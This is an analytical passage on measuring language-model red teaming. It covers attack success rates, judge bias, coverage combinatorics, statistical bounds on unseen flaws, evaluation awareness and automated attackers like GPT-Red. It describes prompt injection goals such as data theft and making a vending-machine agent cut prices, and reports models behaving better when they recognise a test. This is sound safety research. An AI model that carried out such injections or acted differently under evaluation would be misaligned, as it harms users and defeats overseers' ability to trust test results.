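As a measure of general ability, they used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They converted the scores to a scale without upper or lower limits, using the *logit* of a share *p*:

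logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The *capability gap* is then the difference between the two sides:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker did better on the exam, and a gap of zero means that the two are level. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate. On the ordinary percentage scale the line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve:

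success rate = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*k* × gap + *b*)</sup>)

Here *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* sets how well an attacker does against a target of equal ability. The median line across the targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, an attacker succeeds on about 31 percent of requests against an equally able target. If the target scores 0.6 on the exam and the attacker only 0.3, the rate falls to about 5 percent, so the same model would look six times as safe with the weaker tester.

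Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human red teamers will do as models improve. They treated a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and varied the target's score. By the median line, this person succeeds on 64 percent of requests against a target that scores 0.80, 31 percent against one that scores 0.898, and 11 percent against one that scores 0.95. They conclude that manual testing will lose its effectiveness once models surpass human ability, and that automated attackers will have to replace it.

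The curve is a strong result for models that attack models. It also predicted quite well how some leading closed models would do, although the researchers hadn't used them to fit it. The forecast for people is much weaker, because no people took part in the study and the score of 0.898 is an assumption. An exam score is also an odd measure of a red teamer's skill, since someone who has broken into dozens of chatbots may know no organic chemistry. Among the models, attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social science parts of the exam, such as psychology, than with scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure directly.

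Human testers also learn during an exercise. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who finds a weakness with one request will use it in the next, and that their four methods don't cover everything a person might try. They add that training could make a weak model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests.

The exam score is also a poor predictor for some target models. Four early Llama models from Meta were far harder to break than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the forecast. They suspect that heavy safety training explains the difference.

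AISI found similar evidence when it compared models' scores on hard science questions with how well they resisted attacks that people had devised for a public competition. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), and AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. This doesn't refute the curve, since the exam, the tasks and the attackers were all different. But a forecast about human testers should give more weight to data from human attackers, and in those data more capable models were hardly any safer. AISI's experts also still broke GPT-5.6 within hours in 2026, although finding a universal jailbreak with inside access is a different outcome from a success rate over 50 requests.

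### When two success rates can be compared

If a model's attack success rate can be 5 percent with one attacker and 31 percent with another, comparing rates from different exercises is risky. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains when such comparisons make sense. An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival for all similar patients. What counts as success, which harmful requests the testers are meant to represent, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information, define that probability. For a comparison to be valid, the two probabilities must be worth comparing and each exercise must have measured its own accurately.

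Published comparisons often give one attack method more attempts than another. In one case, researchers reported that their method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and a rival method on 31 percent. They had collected 392 replies per request with their own method and picked the most promising, but collected only one per request with the rival. If each attempt at a request has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98 percent of the time, so the reported gap can't show which method is better.

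A high success rate can come from persistence rather than skill. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83 percent of 160 unaltered requests got at least one successful reply from a Llama 2 model when each was sent 50 times. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods scored 88 percent on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the specialised method clearly had little room to improve on repetition.

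The retailer could be misled in the same way. Suppose it has to choose between assistants from two suppliers, and each supplier has published a red team result. Assistant A gives in to 1 percent of attempts and assistant B to 5 percent, so A is safer. The retailer doesn't know this. It sees only the share of goals that each red team achieved. If every goal is equally hard and the attempts are independent, a team that makes *n* attempts at each goal will achieve a share of

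1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. Supplier A hired a persistent team that made 100 attempts per goal, and supplier B's team made 10.

| | Chance per attempt | Attempts per goal | Goals achieved | Goals achieved with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1% | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Assistant B | 5% | 10 | 40% | 40% |

The safer assistant has the worse published result because its supplier tested it harder. More skilled testers would worsen the result just as more persistent ones do, because each attempt would be more likely to succeed. A retailer that chooses between the assistants based only on the lower number would reward the supplier that hired weaker testers.

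The judge can also reverse a ranking. Let *a* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the measured rate is

*h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50 percent of the time. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both but makes different mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless replies on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 percent on the second. With these error rates, the second system could look worse even if it were safer. If the true success rates were 30 percent on the first system and 20 percent on the second, the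 measured rates would be 34 and 42 percent.

Judges make mistakes more often on some systems than on others. In one case the paper cites, two automatic judges often marked one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. A larger sample reduces random error but not the judge's bias. The remedy is to check the judge separately on each system and publish its error rates, which studies rarely do.

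Readers can still compare results from the same exercise. OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, come from the same set of cyber jailbreak tests. Comparing them is much more reliable than comparing two companies' figures, although the judging could still favour one of the models. Comparisons within the table from Guo and colleagues are more reliable still, because a program applied fixed rules to every reply.

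### Whether hours are a better measure

A tester could still argue that measuring the hours an expert needs to break a system for the first time avoids the problem, because that figure means roughly the same thing in any exercise. It approximates the effort an attack takes, which matters to attackers. It also remains informative when every system eventually breaks, as every system AISI tested did.

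AISI's two figures are a fair test of this reply, and they show a problem with when the timing starts. The 10 minutes cover finding and applying a public attack but not the time somebody else had already spent inventing it, whereas the 7 hours include the invention. This is the right comparison for an attacker on the day of the test, who could also have looked up the public method. But as a measure of how strong the safeguards are, it mixes their quality with which attacks happened to be public. If someone published the 7-hour attack and the developer did nothing, the second system would also take 10 minutes to break.

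Each figure also comes from a single search, and how long a search takes depends partly on luck. As a rough model, suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a break in each minute of searching. The search times for two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5 percent of the time. So the second system was probably harder to break, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Under the same model, a 95 percent interval for the true ratio between the average search times would run from roughly 1 to more than 1,000. Real search times probably vary less than this, which would narrow the interval, but two measurements aren't enough to tell by how much.

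The time needed to develop an attack also depends on who is doing it. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the 7 hours its expert needed for a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. Total hours across many people are hard to compare with one expert's hours. Anthropic's crowd spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's expert needed a little over seven on another system. The ratio of these times doesn't measure the relative strength of the two systems' defences, because the exercises differed in their testers, their questions and their rules for success.

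Timing of a jailbreak also stops when the model complies. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use. Checking the answer for either problem takes subject knowledge, and possibly much more time than the jailbreak did.

The hours testers take to break a system are therefore a good way to rank systems if the same team tests them with the same access, requests and stopping rule, but a poor forecast of how long a particular criminal would need. More testers would help with both uses. With five experts working separately on each system, the rough model suggests we could estimate the ratio between two systems' times to within a factor of about four either way. The experts' individual times would also show how much the result depends on who does the testing. For a system that takes an average of 7 hours to break, this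 would take about 35 hours of expert time, less than half the time Trajectory Labs put into Fable 5.1.

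## Why no team can cover every way of attacking

Skilled testers get more done in an hour, but they still have to choose what to test. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the main objective of red teaming as covering a system's entire "harm surface". No team can do this for a general-purpose AI system, because the number of things to try grows by multiplication.

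### Counting the combinations

Suppose the furniture retailer's testers wanted to try every kind of attack on the assistant at least once. They list 20 harms, from leaked addresses to insults, and 10 languages that customers speak. An attack can arrive as a chat message, an email, a photo or an attached document. The conversation can last for one message, a few, dozens or hundreds. The attacker can target the order lookup, the inbox or the refund tool. The retailer also runs the assistant in four configurations.

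| Choice | Options | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 20 | 20 |
| Language | 10 | 200 |
| Input form | 4 | 800 |
| Conversation length | 4 | 3,200 |
| Tool | 3 | 9,600 |
| Configuration | 4 | 38,400 |

At 400 conversations a week, the team would need 96 weeks to hold one conversation per combination. The list also leaves out the method of attack. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a toolkit from their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. It has more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways to transform a prompt. If the retailer's team paired every method with every transformation, it would have about 778 million combinations to test. A program that held ten conversations a second would need about two and a half years to run them all, and a fourth tool would add ten months.

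Testers may not need to try every combination, because many share a flaw. The order lookup would have leaked addresses in any language, so a team that found the leak in English could skip the other nine. But testers can't be sure which combinations share a flaw until they have found it. Trying each combination once also isn't enough, since each allows countless wordings and a model may answer the same wording differently each time.

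A coverage score depends on the list of threat categories it uses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated red team's coverage by how many of six threat categories its attacks activate. A red team could get the top score by finding one flaw in each category, even if it had barely explored any of them.

### Breadth against depth

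A team that can't try everything has to choose between testing many kinds of attack briefly and testing a few thoroughly. The newsletter essay *Red-teaming* gives an example from cybersecurity. A team could spend all its time on whether a model helps with open redirects, a trick that sends people from a trusted website to a hostile one. It would learn a lot about that attack and nothing about whether the model would help build a phishing site. If it instead tried phishing, malware and several other attacks, it would understand none of them well.

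If attempts were independent, a team would find more flaws by trying many combinations once than by trying a few repeatedly. Suppose one combination in ten has a flaw, and each conversation with a flawed combination has a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw. A team that spreads 400 conversations over 400 combinations will find two flaws on average. A team that holds 20 conversations on each of 20 combinations will find about 1.3, because some of its successful conversations will expose flaws it has already found.

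But testers learn from failed attempts, which is a reason to spend longer on fewer topics. AISI's expert needed more than seven hours to invent an attack on one system's biological safeguards. If the expert had split those hours among 40 topics, the result would probably have been 40 null results. A sensible compromise is to test many topics quickly, then spend long sessions on the ones where something nearly worked. Readers then need to know how long testers spent on each topic, since a null result after ten minutes is much weaker evidence than one after seven hours.

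Large groups of public participants can bring languages and experience that a small team lacks. Kennedy and colleagues report on a 2024 exercise, open to any adult living in the United States, that enrolled 457 people. Another exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covered nine countries and languages. But the organisers still choose the tasks. Participants in the US exercise attacked a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide, which left most uses of the underlying models untested.

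### Attacks that nobody has listed

A red team can't estimate how a system would handle every type of attack by testing a random sample of the 778 million combinations on its list. A pollster can estimate the opinion of a whole country from a thousand interviews because every voter has some chance of selection. A type of attack that nobody has thought of isn't on the team's list, so it has no chance of selection, however large the sample.

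New product features create gaps in a team's coverage. Dheekonda and colleagues list attacks on the connections between a model and its tools, and on the trust between AI agents that work together. Someone listing attacks on chatbots before they had tools or worked together would have had no reason to include either kind.

*Red-teaming* describes the discipline as a way to turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". That can happen when a curious tester tries something odd that isn't on the list of planned tests. Testers should therefore have some time for unplanned testing, but nobody can calculate the odds that it will work.

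### What a run of clean trials proves

Within a list, the calculation is simple. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of random trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

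1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 percent

The retailer's null result on refunds is much weaker. Even if all 400 conversations had been independent attempts to get a refund, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.75 percent. By Kaur's stricter count, they amount to three attempts. The shortcut doesn't work for so few, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent.

Large products need far more trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that gets a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, or one a day on average. To rule out a higher rate, a tester would need three million trials without a harmful answer.

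Angell and colleagues also showed how much testers can miss by trying each request only once. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When they let its answers vary and made each request 10,000 times, 74.0 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

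With so many samples, even rare errors by the automatic judge could greatly distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests as failures even if every reply were harmless. The Olmo result implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's harmless replies. If the judge was as accurate on Llama's replies, its errors would explain only a small part of the 74 percent.

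### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average failure rate over the inputs that testers drew from, but attackers don't draw inputs at random. A model might fail every time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 97 percent chance of seeing no failure, and will then correctly conclude that the average rate is below 0.1 percent. An attacker who finds one of the failing prompts will succeed every time they use it, and so will everyone they share it with.

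Developers can imitate attackers more closely by testing with programs that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers change their approach during the conversation. The model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts allowed. This rule reflects a determined attacker better than an average over attempts does.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79 percent of prompt injection attacks delivered through outside material, up from 96.23 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, compared with about 18 before. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts in minutes. An attacker who learns from each failure, or who has a better method than OpenAI's programs, might need far fewer.

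### The discovery curve

When testers do find flaws, the pattern of their finds contains some information about what they missed. The simplest way to use it is to ask how the chance of finding a flaw grows with the number of teams. If each team has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of *k* teams finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

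| Chance that one team finds the flaw | 1 team | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The first few teams find the easy flaws, and later teams find fewer new ones. A developer can't tell from this alone whether few flaws remain or the remaining ones are hard to find. If each team has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, it would take about 300 teams to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

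The formula holds only if every team has the same chance of finding the flaw and one team's miss doesn't make another's more likely. Real teams often share training and assumptions, so extra teams usually add less than the table shows. Testers also need a value for *p*, which they can't get from flaws that nobody found. A developer could estimate it by planting flaws as positive controls, if these are about as hard to find as the real ones.

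### Flaws found only once

The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the flaws that turned up exactly once. If testers keep running into the same few flaws, they have probably met most of the common ones. If nearly every find is new, many flaws probably remain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing tackled a problem of this kind during the Second World War as part of their work on German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). For *n* trials in which *s* flaws appeared exactly once,

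chance that the next trial reveals a new flaw ≈ *s*/*n*

Suppose the retailer has a program hold 400 random conversations, which reveal eight flaws, four of them only once. The estimated chance of a new flaw is 4/400, or 1 percent. In its original week, the human team found the address leak three times and no other flaws, so *s* is 0 and the estimate is also 0, which is not credible.

The sample is simply too small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare the flaws are. With 95 percent confidence, the error is no more than

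1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

The worst-case error is 26 percentage points for 400 trials, far larger than an estimate of 1 percent, and 1.6 points for 100,000 trials. The typical error is smaller, but the method is better suited to programs that make many attempts than to people who make a few hundred. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate, from samples of about 100,000 queries, how much knowledge a language model has not yet shown.

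Biologists have a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to *fuzzers*, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate can give an upper bound on the risk of an error even when a fuzzer has found none. This works because the tester can count every distinct behaviour of the program, harmless or not, and an unseen error would also be a new behaviour. It's harder with a chatbot because nearly every reply is new text, so somebody has to decide which replies count as the same behaviour.

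The estimate also depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's estimate is the chance that the fuzzer itself will meet an unknown defect next. If the trials come from ordinary users, the same formula estimates that chance for the next user. Likewise, a red team's estimate applies to the team's own next attempt. It may differ greatly from the risk to an honest user, and it doesn't measure what a better attacker would find.

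Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but a single estimate can still be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the estimate was at or above the true value only 53 percent of the time.

The method requires independent trials from the same source, on a system that doesn't change. Human red teamers break the independence requirement when they follow one success with similar attempts. The repeats reduce the number of flaws found only once, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Böhme found that estimates for a fuzzer that adapts in a similar way still became more accurate as testing continued, but those tests ran for a total of 8.2 months on six programs. The method also requires a record of every repeat, because a report that lists each flaw once would make every flaw look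 like a single find.

### Two teams and their overlap

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many flaws exist, not how likely anyone is to encounter one. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its 15 finds are half of the total, about 30 flaws exist:

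20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard error calculation puts the upper end of the 95 percent range at about 36 flaws in total, or 11 unseen.

That range accounts only for chance. The method also requires that the system stays the same between the two tests, that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, that the teams work independently, and that each team is as likely to find one flaw as another. The last condition almost never holds in red teaming. For example, a system might have 12 easy flaws, each of which either team finds 90 percent of the time, and 138 hard ones, of which the first team finds about 7 percent and the second about 3 percent. On average, the teams would again find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The method would therefore still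 estimate that five flaws remain unseen, but the actual number would be 125.

Teams that specialise in different areas create the opposite error. They find few of the same flaws, so the formula overestimates the total. With two general teams, an underestimate seems more likely, because both tend to find the easy flaws. A large estimate gives the retailer a reason to keep testing, but a small one is little reassurance.

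Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object to counting flaws on more basic grounds, since ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in page. The number matters even less to an attacker, who needs only one good flaw.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

All three estimates treat a trial as either a success or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a probability of one in 10,000. The highest probabilities in a small test help to predict the highest among a much larger number of queries.

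Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the worst query to expect among *n*. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple rule:

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>

The constants *C* and *c* come from a line fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 works one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln *Q* by two thirds, so the rule predicts that the worst query in 10,000 will work about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer whose 1,000 test attacks all failed could learn that a real danger will probably appear at 100,000 queries.

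The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method's forecasts for the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. The method's forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average.

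If a forecast is accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can judge whether a problem will probably appear in the first week or never. But the forecast is reliable only if real use involves the same kinds of query as the test and attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They also checked forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used, while popular products handle billions.

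Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples the measurements needed. They built a deliberately less safe version of each model, collected its harmful replies, and gave each reply less weight the more the unsafe version had raised its probability. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. Any forecast may therefore be wrong, because real users may phrase their requests differently from the testers.

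### Testing the model but not the product

A large sample doesn't help if the testers are testing the wrong target. CSET observes that most exercises test a model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about involve the system around it. An app built on a language model may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and some failures, such as the retailer's address leak, appear only when these parts interact.

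Testing the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is. The jailbreak section of the Astra card reports tests of the main model without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says so clearly, and the choice is reasonable because it shows how strong one layer is. But the result doesn't give the failure rate of ChatGPT, or of a company's assistant that can read email and make payments.

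Testing the whole product costs more and has to start again whenever any part changes. CSET suggests supplementing this testing with releases to small groups of users, whose ordinary behaviour may show red teamers where to look. Testers should still examine the model on its own, because a weakness there may affect every product built on it.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, could undermine every calculation above. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, more clean trials of the same kind won't correct the error.

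Models' ability to tell tests from real use is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied also represent the difference internally.

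Some of this ability may come from superficial clues. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores on real conversations, and they partly corrected for this. They also asked the models directly, but a model that can answer the question when asked may never consider it during ordinary work, or may consider it and behave the same way.

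The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic weakened the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment that increased misaligned behaviour, though he cautions that the cause is not settled.

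Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), edited what open-weight models wrote in their reasoning about being tested, and found at most a small effect on the answers. The two sets of results may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so deleting the written remark may leave the recognition in place. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. The studies also used different models, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the effect varies in size and direction from one model to another.

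*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same reason (quoted in Willison, 2025). That set consisted of many variants of just three extreme scenarios, which made the problem worse because a model that recognised one scenario would probably recognise all its variants.

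OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section of the Astra card six days after publishing it. It wrote that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. The warning matters most for tests of what a model does on its own initiative, and less when testers get a harmful answer, because a model that gives dangerous help even when it suspects a test has shown a real flaw.

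### When ranking matters more than coverage

A developer can reply that it never needed full coverage. A team with five days should spend most of them testing for address leaks, which can endanger customers, rather than rude answers, for which the retailer can apologize. Prioritizing tests by the severity and likelihood of each risk gives more protection than spreading the same effort evenly over 38,400 combinations.

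The reply is strongest when the worst outcomes are few and known, and the developer can block them whatever the attack. Once the retailer has restricted the order lookup, its testers need to check that the restriction works, rather than try every way of asking the assistant for a stranger's address. The 100-dollar limit on refunds works similarly. CSET suggests designing exercises around a short list of things a model is allowed to do, rather than a long list of things it isn't.

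A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to restrict in this way, because the harmful outcome may be the text of an answer. The ranking then depends on somebody's guess about which harms matter. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that current exercises tend to favour risks that are easy to measure, fit regulations or have caused public controversy. A serious risk with none of these features may be ranked low. Attackers can also target whatever the developer has ranked low and tested least.

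*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker NVIDIA 50 percent for prioritising risks by severity, likelihood and how easily people could control them. It gave the company only 10 percent for its plans to learn from red teaming, because those plans covered only risks that NVIDIA had already specified. The paper recommended open-ended red teaming, with a fresh analysis whenever testers discover a new kind of risk.

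When developers rank rare and severe harms, likelihood is the least reliable part of the ranking. If the estimate comes from tests, the rule of three applies to it too, and a few thousand clean trials can't distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. Developers should therefore rank such harms mainly by severity. They should also set aside part of each exercise for testers to explore whatever they like, since a ranking can only include risks somebody has already thought of.

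## Whether automated red teaming removes the limits of skill and coverage

In an automated red team, a language model writes the attacks in place of a person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the July announcement of the company's automated red teamer, existing methods don't scale and had become a bottleneck. OpenAI's latest models had also scored close to the maximum on the usual robustness tests. A model trained to attack could ease the limits of both skill and coverage, because it can work without an expert operating it.

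### An attacker, a target and a judge

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to automate its search for refund fraud. It needs an attacking model, a copy of the assistant as the target, and a judge, which can be another model or a simple program. Someone gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a refund for a sofa that nobody returned. The attacker writes an email, the assistant handles it, and the judge checks whether the assistant issued a refund. The attacker then reads what the assistant did and tries again.

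Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared an attacker that read the target's reactions and revised its attempts with one that started afresh each time. With the same number of queries, the attacker that revised its attempts succeeded on a larger share of tasks, and its lead grew as both made more queries.

A developer can also train the attacker through *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The developer must reward only valid failures. If the retailer's attacker could edit the refund software, it would get a refund every time and the retailer would learn nothing. Wallace and colleagues therefore checked each attack against their threat model and gave no reward to attacks that broke its rules.

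### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it by *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or answering email, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red can change one thing that the target will read. It practises on the target, then submits a final attack, and earns a reward if that attack is valid and works. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

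In early runs with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training it against many targets with different weaknesses. Attacks that had broken one of nine targets often failed when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's own weak points.

The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Few other organisations could afford to repeat it, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red in-house. Outsiders therefore can't run it on their own products or use it to check OpenAI's results.

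### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios from a prompt injection contest held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and people in 13 percent, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026).

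Part of this lead comes from practice on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without access to the target did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. The human figure is also an average, so it doesn't show what the best contestants could do.

GPT-Red's special training mattered most on hard tasks. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and the same ten data theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

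GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order a new item worth at least 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### What the 4 percent means

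OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and ran GPT-Red against the new model in the contest's scenarios. Fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, although it had reliably broken OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

But GPT-Red had supplied the attacks for both training and testing. A model that has learned to resist one attacker will look safer against that attacker than against an unfamiliar one. Wallace and colleagues partly dealt with this by keeping some material out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and all software work. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks in these tests. Scoring errors make a perfect result impossible in some of them, but the results are still well below 96 percent. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written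 attack from the contest, after a person corrected one grading mistake. How vulnerable the model looks therefore depends on the test.

OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all prompt injections in the company's tests, but this shows progress since GPT-5.6 only if both models faced comparable attacks and scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues also describe what GPT-Red covers less well. Their threat model always gives the attacker a single point of attack, either one tool's response or a set of unprotected files, so it excludes an attacker who controls both a website and an email account. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and getting models to answer harmful requests they should refuse. The researchers add in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover.

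### When people beat the machines

Nine months before the GPT-Red announcement, a comparison between people and an automated attacker had produced the opposite result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included adding warnings to the model's instructions, training the model on known attacks, filtering its inputs, and relying on a secret that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

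Those papers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. One defence had let through 2 percent of a standard set of attacks. An automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting attacks based on the results, raised the success rate to 96 percent.

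The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The contestants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69 percent, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

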